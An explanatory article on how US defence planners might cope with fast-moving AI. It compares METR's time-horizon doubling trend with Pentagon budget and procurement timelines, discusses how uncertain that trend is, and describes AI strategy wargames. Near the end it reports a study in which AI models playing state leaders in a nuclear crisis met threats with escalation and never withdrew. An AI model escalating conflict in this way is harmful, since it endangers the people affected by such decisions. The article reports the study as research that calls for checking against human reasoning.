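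Public defiance is also riskier in China. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. American planners should therefore assume that the Chinese armed forces can use any Chinese model they want, even if its developer has no military ties.

But Beijing's control over companies does not by itself produce better AI, and it did not make Huawei's chips good enough for DeepSeek's R2 training run. Beijing also cannot recall the open-weight models that Chinese developers have published. Anyone may use them, including the Pentagon, though it would have to worry about hidden flaws.

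### Models change faster than plans

The non-profit METR tests how well AI models perform long tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The Pentagon starts preparing a budget roughly two years before it spends the money. At the current rate, time horizons would grow in those 24 months by a factor of

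2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 102

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would bring that to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

The table compares this trend with how long several government and industrial projects take. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025.

| Project | Time | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
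|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command | 10 months | 7 times | 2.7 times |
| Vetting Anthropic for secret work | 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
| Preparing a Pentagon budget | 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |
| Developing a chip process and reaching high volume | 5 years | 100,000 times | 380 times |

The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring the Pentagon's drone efforts together. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to start work, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That is quick for a new military organisation, but AI models could change a great deal before then. Founding documents that specify what today's software can do may be out of date by the time the command opens. Settling who tests new models and who can approve them would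 be more useful.

Hardware takes much longer. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, but the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. The developers of SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for federal permission in 2008 and started building in 2023. A planner can keep a drone useful for longer by buying one that accepts new software. But the planner then has to rely on whoever writes that software, which was Katsas's concern about Anthropic.

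### How far can the trend be trusted?

The five-year figure of 100,000 is a warning about extrapolation more than a forecast. Growth on that scale would turn a time horizon of 27 hours into about 1,400 years of full-time work, which no existing task could test. Even over two years, small errors in the doubling time matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a change of 10 per cent either way would put two-year growth anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold.

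The horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, that is an error of about four months, so it matters less to a planner than an error in the trend.

Long tasks are also hard to calibrate. In January, METR (2026) said it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Soon afterwards, it estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year but felt within weeks that this was much too low. The 27 hours reported in November is close to that prediction, although METR has since changed its tasks.

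Military work differs from these tests in other ways too. A 50% success rate may be enough for a programmer who can check the result, but not for an officer choosing a target. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real work depends on background knowledge. Models also do worse where success is harder to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planning a blockade is probably more like designing those tests than like writing a program that either runs or fails.

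The best evidence about future models is inside the companies. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, and the study suggested that AI might be making progress about twice as fast, according to Newsroom America. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government could demand to see more but might not get a clear answer, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what the evidence meant.

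### What planners can learn from games

When forecasts are this uncertain, officials can use games to practise decisions they may have to make. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes simulated Chinese invasions of Taiwan and draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players take the roles of governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The organisers repeatedly saw corporate and national interests conflict. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Weak cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

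These are the organisers' observations, not results from a controlled experiment, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely any outcome is. They are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. An official who has played through a company's refusal to cooperate may think to arrange a second supplier before a real dispute starts.

AI models can play such games too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival states in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to give way or withdraw, even under severe pressure. The study recommends checking such simulations against how people reason before using them for strategy. A defence ministry would have to repeat those checks whenever a company updated its model, because the new version might handle the same crisis differently.
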